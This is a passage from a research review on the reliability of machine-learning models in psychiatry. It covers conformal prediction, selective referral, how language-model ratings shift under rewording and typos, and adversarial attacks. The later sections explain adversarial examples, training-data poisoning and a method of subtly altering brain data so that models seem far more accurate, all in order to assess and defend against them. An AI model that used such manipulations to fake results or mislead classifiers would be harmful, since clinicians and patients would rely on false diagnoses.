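Several recordings per person break this assumption. Suppose the calibration set has 1,900 clips from 19 people. Clips from the same person have similar errors, so a clip from a new person is not exchangeable with the calibration clips, and the 1,900 clips give little more certainty than 19 people would. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (Kafentzis and Selisios, 2026) used 9,772 coughs from 1,105 people and combined each person's coughs into one probability before calibrating, so that each person counted once. Researchers could do the same with speech or video in depression studies.

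The assumption can also fail at a new clinic or in a new year, and the error rate can then rise far above the target. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, the kidney disease study, the five models' answers were meant to contain the true label for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of the original patients but only 21% to 25% of the second group. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (2026) reports that standard methods also fell short of their target on EEGs from new patients. Calibrating on the cases most similar to each new one increased how often the answers contained the true label by up to 20%.

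If only the mix of patients has changed (covariate shift), reweighting can restore the guarantee. Each calibration error gets the weight

*w* = share of such patients at the new clinic / share of such patients in the calibration population.

The new patient also gets a weight, and the method treats this patient's unknown error as larger than all the others. The method then adds up the weights in order of error, starting with the smallest, and sets the cut-off at the first error where the sum reaches 90% of the total weight.

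For example, suppose that 80% of patients at the old clinic were under 60, compared with 20% at the new one. Younger calibration patients get a weight of 0.25 and older ones a weight of 4. With 15 younger and 4 older calibration patients, the weights add up to 19.75. A new patient over 60 brings the total to 23.75, and 90% of that is 21.4. The calibration patients' weights add up to less than this, so none of their errors can serve as the cut-off and the interval has to cover the whole scale. Four older patients are too few for a narrower interval. With ten times as many patients in each age group, the method would give a cut-off.

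Reweighting requires only data from undiagnosed patients at the new clinic to estimate the weights, but errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. It can't help if the same recording should now get a different answer. If only the prevalence has changed, separate cut-offs for each diagnosis remain valid without any weights. In other cases the clinic needs data from its own patients with known scores, and should replace these with more recent data from time to time. These data only change the width of the intervals and don't make the model more accurate.

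### Depression scores from faces

In *Conformal Depression Prediction*, Li and Zhou (2024) applied the method to AVEC 2013 and AVEC 2014, two overlapping collections of face videos labelled with BDI-II scores. They trained two video networks, C3D and SlowFast, whose predictions were off by 6.5 to 7.5 points on average. They calibrated on 30 videos from the first collection and 50 from the second, tested on 50 from each, and aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of true scores fall inside the intervals.

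| Data and network | Basic version: coverage, average width | Adaptive version: coverage, average width |
|---|---|---|
| AVEC 2013, C3D | 91.8%, 22.8 points | 92.0%, 21.5 points |
| AVEC 2013, SlowFast | 95.3%, 28.3 points | 91.3%, 24.1 points |
| AVEC 2014, C3D | 91.5%, 27.5 points | 93.7%, 20.2 points |
| AVEC 2014, SlowFast | 93.9%, 26.3 points | 92.2%, 23.3 points |

Methods without conformal prediction had much lower coverage. It was 67% to 77% for networks that modeled errors as a bell curve, and 18% to 70% for networks trained to predict the ends of the interval directly.

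The basic version puts the same margin on either side of every prediction. The adaptive version divides the predicted scores into 14 bands and, for each band, finds the shortest range that contains about 90% of the calibration clips' true scores. This range need not be centred on the prediction. One clip had a true score of 43 and a prediction of 25. The basic interval, 11 to 39, missed the true score, while the adaptive interval, 10 to 43, included it at its upper limit. For a clip with a true score of 2, the adaptive interval was narrower, at 0 to 11 instead of 0 to 18.

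Li and Zhou also measured coverage at each of the four severity levels in AVEC 2014. At the worst level, the adaptive version raised coverage from 70% to 90% with C3D, but only from 81% to 84% with SlowFast. This improves on a single average, but the method adapts only to the predicted score, so two people with a prediction of 25 get the same interval even if one was filmed in poor light.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Li and Zhou calibrated and scored their intervals on short clips, many from each video. If the clips from one video tend to be all covered or all missed, the standard error of the coverage rate with 50 test videos is about 4 percentage points. The adaptive version spreads 30 or 50 calibration videos over 14 bands, and it uses the same clips to find the ranges and set the cut-offs, so the usual proof doesn't apply. Li and Zhou did not test either version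 on videos from another source. Intervals 20 to 28 points wide are also a practical problem because they will often span three or four severity levels.

*Auditing Construct Overlap in Explainable Machine Learning* (2026) uses conformal prediction to put intervals around predictions of students' burnout and depression scores, with 89 students for calibration and 89 for evaluation. The models explained about 41% of the variation in scores, so their errors are about 77% as large as the errors from predicting the average score for everyone, and the intervals can be only about a quarter narrower than without a model. Much of this gain came from one predictor, trait anxiety, which counted about ten times as much as the next.

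### Letting a model withhold its answer

A diagnostic model with 90% coverage includes the true label in its answer for 90% of patients, but it can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it gives a single label. Suppose it gives both possible labels to 400 of 1,000 patients. Those answers always contain the true label, so if the model misses it for 100 patients, all 100 are among the 600 who got a single label, and the error rate in that group is 17%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a variant called conformal triage, which sorts patients into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups and guarantees how often the high-risk and low-risk labels are correct.

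Selective prediction is a simpler approach, in which the model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. Kintsugi's middle band is an example. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces the approach back to 1957.

To judge such a system, researchers sort the test cases by confidence and plot the error rate against the share of cases answered. A smaller area under this curve is better. Suppose a model is wrong about three of ten patients, those ranked sixth, ninth and tenth in confidence. Its error rate is 30% if it answers all ten, 12.5% if it answers the top eight, and zero if it answers the top five. If confidence had nothing to do with accuracy, the curve would stay close to 30%.

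The result depends on the confidence score. *DepressLLM* adds up the probabilities that its language model assigns to all PHQ-9 scores at or above the cut-off. If the total is *P*, the confidence score is 2 × |*P* − 0.5|, which is 0 when *P* is 50% and 1 when *P* is 0% or 100%. Because the confidence score comes from a single probability, it can be high even for a patient unlike those in the training data.

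In *R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026), GPT-4.1 collects quotations about symptoms from an interview or a person's Reddit posts, and a smaller network uses them to estimate the probability of depression 30 times with dropout. The system withholds its answer if the variance of these estimates exceeds 0.025, a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, or if a measure of how much symptom evidence the text contains falls below 0.30. The second condition is sensible because a network's estimates can agree even when the person has said almost nothing relevant.

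Saidi and Almulla's system withheld its answer in 8.7% of cases, recommended follow-up screening in 22.9% and routine monitoring in 68.4%. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of the study's 909 Reddit users but not of its 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, so they probably describe the Reddit users. The AUC of 0.89 on DAIC-WOZ is for the model as a whole, and the paper gives no error rate for the answered cases alone, so the results don't show whether withholding answers made the rest more reliable. The paper also labels three of its results tables "Expected", including the comparison of different language models, so it is unclear whether those numbers are measurements.

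### A hundred per cent accuracy, after passing on half the cases

Moon, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling*, provide the numbers that R-GCRED lacks. They trained a language model on Korean counselling sessions with children to detect neglect and emotional, physical and sexual abuse. The labels came from counsellors' own assessments, and an answer counted as correct only if all four labels were right. On 321 new children, 90.7% of the answers were correct. The researchers then passed the least certain cases to counsellors and calculated the accuracy of the whole system, assuming that counsellors were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time:

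| Cases passed on | Model's errors on the rest | Counsellors 100% right | 90% right | 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 321 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| 80 (24.9%) | 12 of 241 | 96.3% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| 172 (53.6%) | 0 of 149 | 100% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| All 321 | – | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

With 172 cases passed on, the model made no errors on the other 149. But Moon and colleagues tried many thresholds on the test cases, and the last error disappeared at roughly this one. The model would probably make a few errors on a new set of cases it was confident about. Even without this problem, no errors in 149 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%.

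The last column shows that referral can lower overall accuracy. All 30 of the model's errors were among the 172 referred cases, but it was right about the other 142, or 83%. Counsellors would do worse than the model if they were right about fewer than 142 of these cases.

Counsellors may well find the referred cases hard too. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) treats results that assume perfect reviewers as an upper bound, because referred cases are more often ambiguous. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists predicted patients' remission before and after seeing a model's output. They changed about a quarter of their predictions, roughly as often for the worse as for the better, and their average accuracy did not improve. A clinic therefore needs to measure how accurate its clinicians are on the referred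 cases and whether the model's output helps them.

The confidence score must also vary enough to be useful. A second language model in Moon and colleagues' study was about as accurate as the first, but it assigned maximum confidence to its answers for 255 of the 321 children. Nine of those answers were wrong, and no threshold could separate them from the correct ones.

### Who bears the cost?

Clinicians have to review the cases a model refers. Moon and colleagues cite an average of 76 cases a month for a South Korean child counsellor in 2020. If the model referred 53.6% of them, the counsellor would still review about 41. Even this overstates how much the model would reduce the workload, because about 150 of the 321 children in the test had suffered at least one kind of abuse and would need a counsellor however certain the model was.

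A clinic can weigh these costs by referring a patient if

chance that the model is wrong > chance that the clinician is wrong + cost of a review / cost of an error.

If clinicians are wrong about 10% of such patients and an error is 20 times as bad as an extra review, the clinic should refer every patient for whom the model has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. This works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated on local patients. Some errors are also worse than others. Saidi and Almulla assume that missing a depressed person is twice as bad as a false alarm, so their system recommends follow-up whenever the probability of depression is above one in three. They chose the 2:1 ratio for the experiment and did not derive it from clinical or economic data.

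Some cases should go to a clinician even when the model is confident. The study of patient messages recommends human review of every message labelled urgent or an emergency. It suggests that future systems could accept some low-risk labels automatically if several models agree and the system is audited regularly.

Withholding an answer also burdens patients, who can face another questionnaire or a longer wait. This burden may fall mainly on certain groups. For example, a speech model trained mostly on native speakers might refer 15% of them and 40% of people with a strong foreign accent. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) shows how to check for this in software that predicts students' answers. When the software passed the most uncertain 20% of its predictions to teachers, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Across four groups of students ranked by ability, the share passed on ranged from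 16% to 23% and was lowest in the weakest group.

Similar referral rates don't prove that a system is fair, because a model can give wrong answers with high confidence for one group. The phone model that confused unemployment with depression might have referred few unemployed people and given many of them a wrong answer. A clinic should therefore compare groups' error rates among answered cases as well as their referral rates. To measure those errors, it has to give diagnostic interviews to a random sample of the patients the model did not refer.

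## Does rewording change what language models conclude?

Most of the models described so far were trained for a single task on labelled patient data. A general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, is instead trained on a huge collection of text to continue whatever text it receives. A clinic can use one without further training by giving it written instructions (a prompt) and the patient's words. To screen patients, the clinic might ask the model to score each PHQ-8 symptom from 0 to 3. To diagnose them, it might list five conditions and ask for the best match. To support them, it might tell the model to reply as a counsellor would.

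The clinic also has to decide how to turn the model's probabilities into a total score. Suppose that, for each of the eight symptoms, the model gives probabilities of 40%, 10%, 20% and 30% to scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The total is 0 if the clinic uses the most likely score for each symptom, but if it uses the average score of 1.4, the total is 11.2, which is above the usual threshold for depression.

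Developers rarely publish the text they use to train language models, so it is hard for outsiders to say what counts as new data. They can't tell how a clinic's patients differ from the training text, or whether it included a public test set. Researchers therefore often keep the clinical facts fixed and change the wording. If two descriptions of the same patient get different diagnoses, at least one diagnosis is wrong, and researchers can see this without knowing the right one. The share of answers that change is called the flip rate, and it can be much higher than the loss of accuracy. If 10 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and 8 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points, but the flip rate is 18%.

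It is hard to reword a case without changing its facts. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (September 2026), a test of triage advice in general medicine, clinicians judged both the original and the reworded cases. Their majority verdict changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the tone of the rewrite, so either the rewrite had altered the meaning or the clinicians were inconsistent. Where the verdict stayed the same, GPT-4o's accuracy at deciding whether a patient needed a visit still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded uncertain. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), clinicians wrote the paraphrases themselves, starting from statements that each introduced one risk factor.

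### Changes to the instructions

In October 2026, *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* compared 880 ways of scoring 189 interviews, apparently from DAIC-WOZ. Each of these "raters" combined one of 11 open models, one of five wordings, a transcript of either the participant's words or the whole conversation, and a method of reading and adding up the answers.

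The raters' AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88. Even among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed on 40% of participants. Most of this disagreement came from differences in how many people they flagged. For example, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, in typical configurations, had almost the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80). But in a group of 100 people, 30 of them above the PHQ-8 threshold, Qwen would flag 24 people and classify 78 correctly, while Mistral would flag 80 and classify 48 correctly.

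Some changes with no clinical meaning had large effects. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points for the typical model and by up to 85 points. Asking the model to answer as a psychiatrist changed only 7% of decisions. Telling it to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the share flagged by 27 points, but that instruction changes the assessment itself, so a different result isn't a fault.

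A clinic can fix part of this problem with local data. The study used 40 labelled participants to reset each rater's cut-off so that the rater flagged about the right share of people. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. However, labelling everyone as not depressed would have been 70% accurate. The raters still disagreed because they rank people differently, which a new cut-off can't change.

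A clinic without labels can still compare answers across several wordings. Raters whose answers were more consistent across wordings tended to have higher AUCs (a rank correlation of 0.71). Consistency between the eight symptoms, which researchers often report as a sign of reliability, was unrelated to AUC across raters. But picking each model's most stable configuration worked no better than a sensible default that used digits instead of letters.

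Irrelevant details can also change a model's score. In *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (April 2026), Panda, Bose and Joshi invented 50 patients with 15 relevant characteristics each and asked four models to score their risk of hospitalisation, using four styles of instruction. They then added up to 50 irrelevant details, such as eye colour and pet preference. With more details, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from the originals under all four styles, and Llama 3.3 70B's under three. Claude Sonnet 4.6's did so under two, though one of those results misses the study's own corrected threshold for significance. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little evidence of an effect under most styles, so the abstract's claim of an effect across all models and prompts is too strong. The invented patients had no real outcomes, so the study measured the scores' stability and not their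 accuracy.

### Typing errors and garbled messages

The broadest test of patients' wording is Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, from March. They tested six general models and six built for mental health or medicine, and altered the text in three ways at three strengths. The percentages are the chance or share of text that each kind of change affects:

| Level | Examples | Low | Medium | High |
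|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Deleting, swapping or repeating letters | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Words | Deleting, replacing or misspelling words | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| Sentences | Adding irrelevant text, changing negation or punctuation | 1% | 5% | 10–20% |

The classification task used SWMH, a set of Reddit posts. The model classified each post under anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression, suicidal thoughts or a general category for people who want to get something off their chest. These labels correspond to Reddit forums and are not clinical diagnoses. The conversation task used ESConv, a set of emotional-support dialogues, and GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 5 on fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness.

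Every model's accuracy at classification fell as the changes got stronger. The largest loss was Simpsybot's, from 50% to 21%, about what guessing among five options would give. In conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost the most, falling from 4.59 to 1.92 overall and from 4.9 to 1.3 on empathy. Xiong and colleagues plot the other losses in charts and rank the models by robustness, with 1 as the most robust. Their ranking seems to have the labels for the two tasks switched, since it contradicts their text about both Simpsybot and Claude. With the labels switched back, the results are:

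| Model | Classification: original accuracy | Robustness rank | Conversation: original score | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 74% | 1 | 4.95 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 3 | 4.59 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 10 | 4.63 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 6 | 4.45 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 9 | 4.28 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 5 | 4.18 | 10 |
| PsycoLLM | 57% | 8 | 3.23 | 1 |
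| SoulChat2 | 56% | 11 | 3.14 | 2 |
| Meditron3-70B | 56% | 4 | 3.55 | 5 |
| MentalLLaMA | 55% | 7 | 3.49 | 9 |
| Simpsybot | 50% | 12 | 3.39 | 3 |
| Meditron3-8B | 50% | 2 | 3.54 | 4 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the specialised models are generally more robust in conversation. But the three models ranked as most robust also had the lowest original scores, so their scores had the least room to fall. The ranking doesn't show which model gives the best replies to a garbled message, which is what a clinic would want to know.

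The strongest changes also go well beyond ordinary typing errors. At a 7% chance per character, deletion alone would damage about 40% of seven-letter words. Some changes also alter the facts, as when adding or removing a "not" turns a suicidal message into a reassuring one and so changes the correct answer. In conversations, a reply that asks what a garbled message means may be sensible but score poorly on empathy. The results at low and medium strengths are therefore more relevant to a clinic than the headline losses. All these changes are random, whereas someone trying to cause an error would choose them deliberately.

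### False beliefs and everyday language

People also make factual mistakes when they describe their health. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (July 2026), Zhao and Yang added a false health claim to each question, along with a warning that it was unsupported. This lowered average accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, while replacing medical terms with everyday ones lowered it by only 1.4 points. The study used 300 questions on biomedical research, medical exams and attitudes to vaccines, so it isn't specific to mental health.

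False claims lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.0 for Qwen2.5 7B, 8.0 for GPT-4.1 nano and 12.4 for Mistral 7B. All four are small models, and larger ones may do better. In Zhao and Yang's table, the confidence intervals with and without false claims overlap for every model except Mistral, although they say the intervals don't overlap. False claims did the most damage when the models judged whether a tweet favoured vaccines, lowering accuracy by 3 to 19 points, probably because the claims were often about the same subject. About 19.5% of answers changed for both Qwen and GPT-4.1 nano, far more than their losses of accuracy suggest.

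Everyday language worsened performance much more in a study with simulated patients. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, tested a chatbot that asks about a patient's history and recommends an antidepressant. They built 60 patient profiles from American health records and had GPT-4.1 play each patient in different styles, for a total of 500 conversations. A patient with limited health literacy might mention "my morning pill you know, the one for my nerves", while a proficient one might say that they take 20 milligrams of fluoxetine daily.

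The chatbot, which also ran on GPT-4.1, had to match each description to a standard medical term. A search listed candidate terms, the language model chose one, and the component that recommends a drug received only that term.

| Patient's style | Correct term chosen |
|---|---|
| Limited health literacy | 47.6% |
| Functional health literacy | 69.6% |
| Proficient health literacy | 81.9% |
| Typical of depression | 62.0% |
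| Typical of illness anxiety | 63.7% |

The errors carried over to the recommendations, where F1 was 0.48 for patients with limited literacy and 0.73 for those with proficient literacy. This matters for fairness because limited health literacy is more common among people with severe depression, as Shawon and colleagues point out.

However, part of the gap comes from missing information. Even a pharmacist couldn't tell which drug "the one for my nerves" is, so the remedy is a follow-up question. Shawon and colleagues mostly blame the ranking of candidates, since the correct term was among the top 20 for 80.2% of descriptions but chosen for only 65.9%. Perfect ranking within those 20 would fix about two fifths of the errors, and the rest need better questions or a better search. The study did not compare its simulated patients with real ones, and because the same model played both roles, both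 may be prone to the same errors.

These results are compatible with the small loss Zhao and Yang found for everyday language, because they replaced individual terms in otherwise complete questions, while the simulated patients were vague throughout a conversation.

### Rare cases in an average score

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, gives each model an overall score. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (October 2026) identified 332 of the conversations as about mental health. Of these, about 89 (26.8%) concerned postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) a suicidal crisis, five (1.5%) eating disorders and three (0.9%) psychosis.

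If a new version of a model completely failed all three psychosis conversations that the old version handled perfectly, its overall score would fall by 0.06 percentage points, and even a separate mental health score would fall by only 0.9 points. In a sample of 500 conversations, the tested systems' mental health scores differed from their overall scores by −0.034 to +0.047, so the models weren't consistently worse at mental health. More importantly, three conversations are too few to judge how a model responds to psychosis, let alone how its responses change with the patient's wording.

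### Is a model's stated confidence reliable?

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by asking the model to state it or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Recent tests of stated confidence mostly use general questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, May 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Psychiatric judgements are often hard, so a stated confidence of 90% may be too high.

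*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence scores 0.81 and one stated with 60% confidence scores 0.36, so lower scores are better. The most accurate model did not have the best calibration, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses and states its actual chance of being right.

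The evidence from mental health is thinner but consistent with this. In the child-abuse study described earlier, one language model gave maximum confidence to most of its answers, including some wrong ones. *Prompts Without Evidence* (March 2026) measured the probabilities of depression that two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Ministral-3-3B, assigned to depressed and healthy people. Mentioning brain imaging in the prompt raised the probabilities for both groups and improved accuracy and calibration. A model that had been giving everyone too low a probability could improve this way without getting any better at telling patients from healthy people, so a good calibration score for one prompt may not hold for another.

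### When the model itself changes

A company can replace the model behind a service while the clinic's prompt stays the same. The best evidence on how this affects psychiatric decisions comes from the study of 880 raters, although it compared different open models rather than successive updates of one commercial product. Switching between sizes of Qwen2.5 changed 21% to 25% of screening decisions, and switching from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B changed 73%. Even running Qwen2.5 7B as a compressed file with different software changed a median of 21% of decisions.

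Newer or larger models are often better, but not at everything. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) summarises Kalinich and colleagues' study of 127 open models on three psychiatric tasks. Performance depended mainly on a model's generation, size and general training, and extra training on mental health did not reliably improve it. In the study of 880 raters, larger models ranked people better but were no better calibrated. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-4o mini had an average F1 of 0.94 at identifying types of crisis, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 did better at rating the severity of suicide risk, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.48.

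Developers have released newer models since these studies, so the exact scores are little help in judging a product a clinic might buy today. A clinic should record the exact model, prompt and software it has tested, and test again when any of them changes. Retesting needn't take many new diagnoses. Suppose a clinic runs the old and new versions on 200 past interviews and 42 screening decisions change. The two versions are equally accurate on the other 158, so clinicians need to review only those 42 to find out which version is right more often.

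## Can deliberate changes to the input flip a prediction, and does adversarial training help?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output, whereas the wording changes in the last section were mostly accidental or random.

### Who would do this?

| Who | Aim | What they can change | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient, employee or claimant | Hide distress, or seem more ill | Their own answers, voice or posts | High, but mostly by simple faking |
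| A researcher or company | Get a better result | The whole dataset | Moderate |
| A contributor of training data | Get paid, or do harm | Part of the training data | Moderate for careless data, low for sabotage |
| An intruder | Cause wrong diagnoses | A recording on its way to the model | Low |

The plausibility ratings are rough judgements, since no deliberate attack on a psychiatric model in use seems to have come to light.

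Patients have the clearest motives. A pilot may hide depression to keep a licence, and someone claiming a disability benefit may exaggerate it. Neither needs to know anything about machine learning, because they can give false answers on a questionnaire, talk cheerfully for 25 seconds, or ask a friend to talk instead. Faking a written statement has also become easier, because anyone can now ask a language model to reword a text to mislead a classifier, as *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) points out.

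Changing the input is harder for an intruder. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) describes attacks on brain-computer interfaces, which let people control a device through EEG. The attacker inserts a program that alters the signal after the software cleans it and before the classifier receives it. Anyone with that much access to a hospital's systems could probably change the diagnosis in the patient's record instead. *Interpretable and Robust AI in EEG Systems* (2023), a survey, calls real-world attacks on EEG systems "rather difficult".

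These changes all happen when the model is used, and each affects one prediction. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the finished model makes errors on honest patients. It is most plausible where developers take data from people they can't check, such as volunteers recruited online, who may enrol several times for the payment and answer at random.

Hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging records face a similar problem, because each sends only its changes to the model and nobody else can inspect its patients' data. *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI* simulated this using dementia scans, with 40% of the participants malicious. With its defence, accuracy on one dataset averaged 68% across several attacks, compared with about 52% for always giving the most common answer. On another dataset, average accuracy was 82.5%, down from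 96.6% in a milder test with 30% malicious participants. Hospitals are unlikely to conspire on this scale, but the same defences might limit the damage from a hospital that records its diagnoses badly.

### Why tiny changes add up

Take a model that calculates the log odds of depression from 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. The features are standardised, so each has a standard deviation of 1 across patients. Now raise every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and lower every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change moves the score by only 0.001, but they all push in the same direction, so the total shift is

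1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0.

This raises the predicted probability of depression from 35% to 59%. If the features are independent, the score's standard deviation across patients is about 0.32, so the shift is more than three standard deviations. Yet the altered data would still have a correlation of about 0.995 with the original.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03. The same attack would shift the score by just 0.1 in a model with only 10 features weighted 0.1 each, even though that model's scores vary just as much between patients.

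A neural network isn't linear, but it behaves almost as if it were when the changes are small enough. Someone who has the network's weights can calculate, for each feature, which direction raises the error. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* tested this on a network that distinguishes two kinds of brain tumour on MRI:

| Size of change, in standard deviations | Predictions flipped, worst direction | Predictions flipped, random direction |
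|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 56.7% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 74.3% | 0% |

At the largest size, the attack flipped 98.5% of predictions for one kind of tumour and 53.7% for the other, a difference the average doesn't show.

*Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome*, a study of children's brain connectivity, suggests that a model's sensitivity to adversarial changes may also indicate how well it copes with ordinary noise. If so, a clinic that doesn't expect attacks would still have a reason to run adversarial tests. But the tumour network is a counterexample, since it was very sensitive to adversarial changes and unaffected by ordinary noise, so a clinic worried about noisy recordings should test its model on them directly.

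### Altering data to improve a result

The most relevant experiment for psychiatry concerns people who want a model to look better than it is. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* (Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost, 2023) used functional brain scans from 245 people: 117 with no diagnosis, 46 with schizophrenia, 44 with bipolar disorder and 38 with ADHD. Each person's data consisted of 35,778 connectivity values, one for every pair of 268 brain regions. The models had to choose between the four groups and were right about 50% of the time, barely better than the 48% they would have scored by labelling everyone as undiagnosed.

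The researchers then altered the data. In outline, they trained a model on most people's data and nudged the other people's values in whatever direction made the model more likely to give the correct diagnosis. They repeated this until they had altered everyone's data.

Models trained from scratch on the altered data were 99% accurate, although the altered data had a correlation of 0.99 with the original. Rosenblatt and colleagues measured this accuracy by nested cross-validation, as an honest researcher who had downloaded the data would. None of the precautions against data leakage would expose the fraud, because the false signal is in both the training and test data. Trying another kind of model wouldn't expose it either, because data altered using any one of three models (a support-vector machine, a logistic regression or a neural network) also raised the accuracy of the other two.

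Rosenblatt and colleagues also made one method appear to beat another. They altered the data in directions that helped a neural network but had little effect on the other method. In one example, three methods had done equally well on the original data, but after the changes the neural network had an accuracy of 77.0%, against 61.8% for a support-vector machine and 62.3% for logistic regression. A company could use this to make its product look better than the industry standard.

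In *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (2023), changes to brain-connectivity data could drastically raise or lower a model's performance. The altered data still had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, and other analyses of the data were unaffected, so a colleague who repeated those analyses would probably not notice anything wrong.

These experiments show that this fraud is possible, but they give no evidence that anyone has committed it. Rosenblatt and colleagues altered connectivity values that software had already calculated, and they note that changes to the raw scans might be less effective. But a dishonest researcher already knows the diagnoses and can alter the data without breaking into a system, so a subtle numerical attack makes more sense for them than for anyone else in the first table.

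### EEG, speech and text

Direct tests on models of other psychiatric data are scarce, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) attacked models that diagnose epilepsy from maps of the brain's electrical activity. They changed either the whole map or only a few points, and both methods easily misled the models. The attackers had full access to the models' weights, which an outsider would not usually have.

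Robustness can depend on the choice of network. In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026), a small network classified altered EEG recordings better than three established networks did on two datasets. The researchers designed the small network themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

*Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong, 2017) altered the sound wave itself. The changes greatly reduced the performance of networks that infer a speaker's characteristics from their voice, while barely affecting the sound quality. *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024) covers several languages and both sexes, and used five attacks that require the model's weights and two that don't. Those two are more realistic for an app user, who sees only the app's output.

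Depression models are probably vulnerable too, because they often use acoustic features similar to those used to detect emotion in short clips, although the two tasks differ. The attack would be harder on a phone call than on a saved file, because the caller would have to alter their voice as they spoke, and the phone's microphone and compression might remove such fine changes.

### How adversarial training works

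Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst small change to each input. It looks for the weights *w* that minimise

average over patients of [ maximum over *r* of L(*x* + *r*, *y*; *w*) ],

where *x* is a patient's data, *y* the correct label, L the model's loss, and *r* a change that moves no feature by more than ε. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Take a patient's data and correct label.
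2. Find the change, within the limit ε, that raises the loss the most.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered data, and usually on the original data as well.

In a linear model, the second step can be solved exactly. The worst change moves the score towards the wrong label by ε × Σ|*w*|, which was 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 in the earlier example. Adversarial training therefore favours models with a small Σ|*w*|, which an elastic net also keeps small.

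This also explains why the method can reduce accuracy on unaltered data. To withstand the attack, the 1,000-feature model has to rely on fewer features or give them less weight. If each feature carries a little real information about the illness, the model loses some of that information. Models that use brain scans may be especially prone to this loss, because any signal of depression in the scans seems to be weak and may be spread over many measures.

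Domain-adversarial training, described earlier, is a different method despite its name. So is TARA, which El-Sappagh and colleagues describe in their review. TARA uses an adversary to make a model's features independent of sensitive characteristics, in one case for predicting who will get mental health treatment. It is not designed to protect against altered inputs.

### Results on unaltered and altered data

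Accuracy on clean (unaltered) data and accuracy under attack are separate results, and some studies report only the first. Khan, Siddiqui and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Health Mentioning Classification of Tweets using Contrastive Adversarial Training*, trained models to recognise tweets that report a real illness and not, for example, a joke about soup curing depression. Depression was one of ten conditions and accounted for 1,579 of the 15,742 tweets. The researchers did not alter the words. They altered the numbers that represent words inside the model, and in one version they also trained the model to give a tweet and its altered copy similar features. The F1 scores on clean tweets, in percent, were:

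| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With similar features as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.84 | 92.51 | 92.86 |
| RoBERTa | 93.13 | 93.53 | 93.74 |

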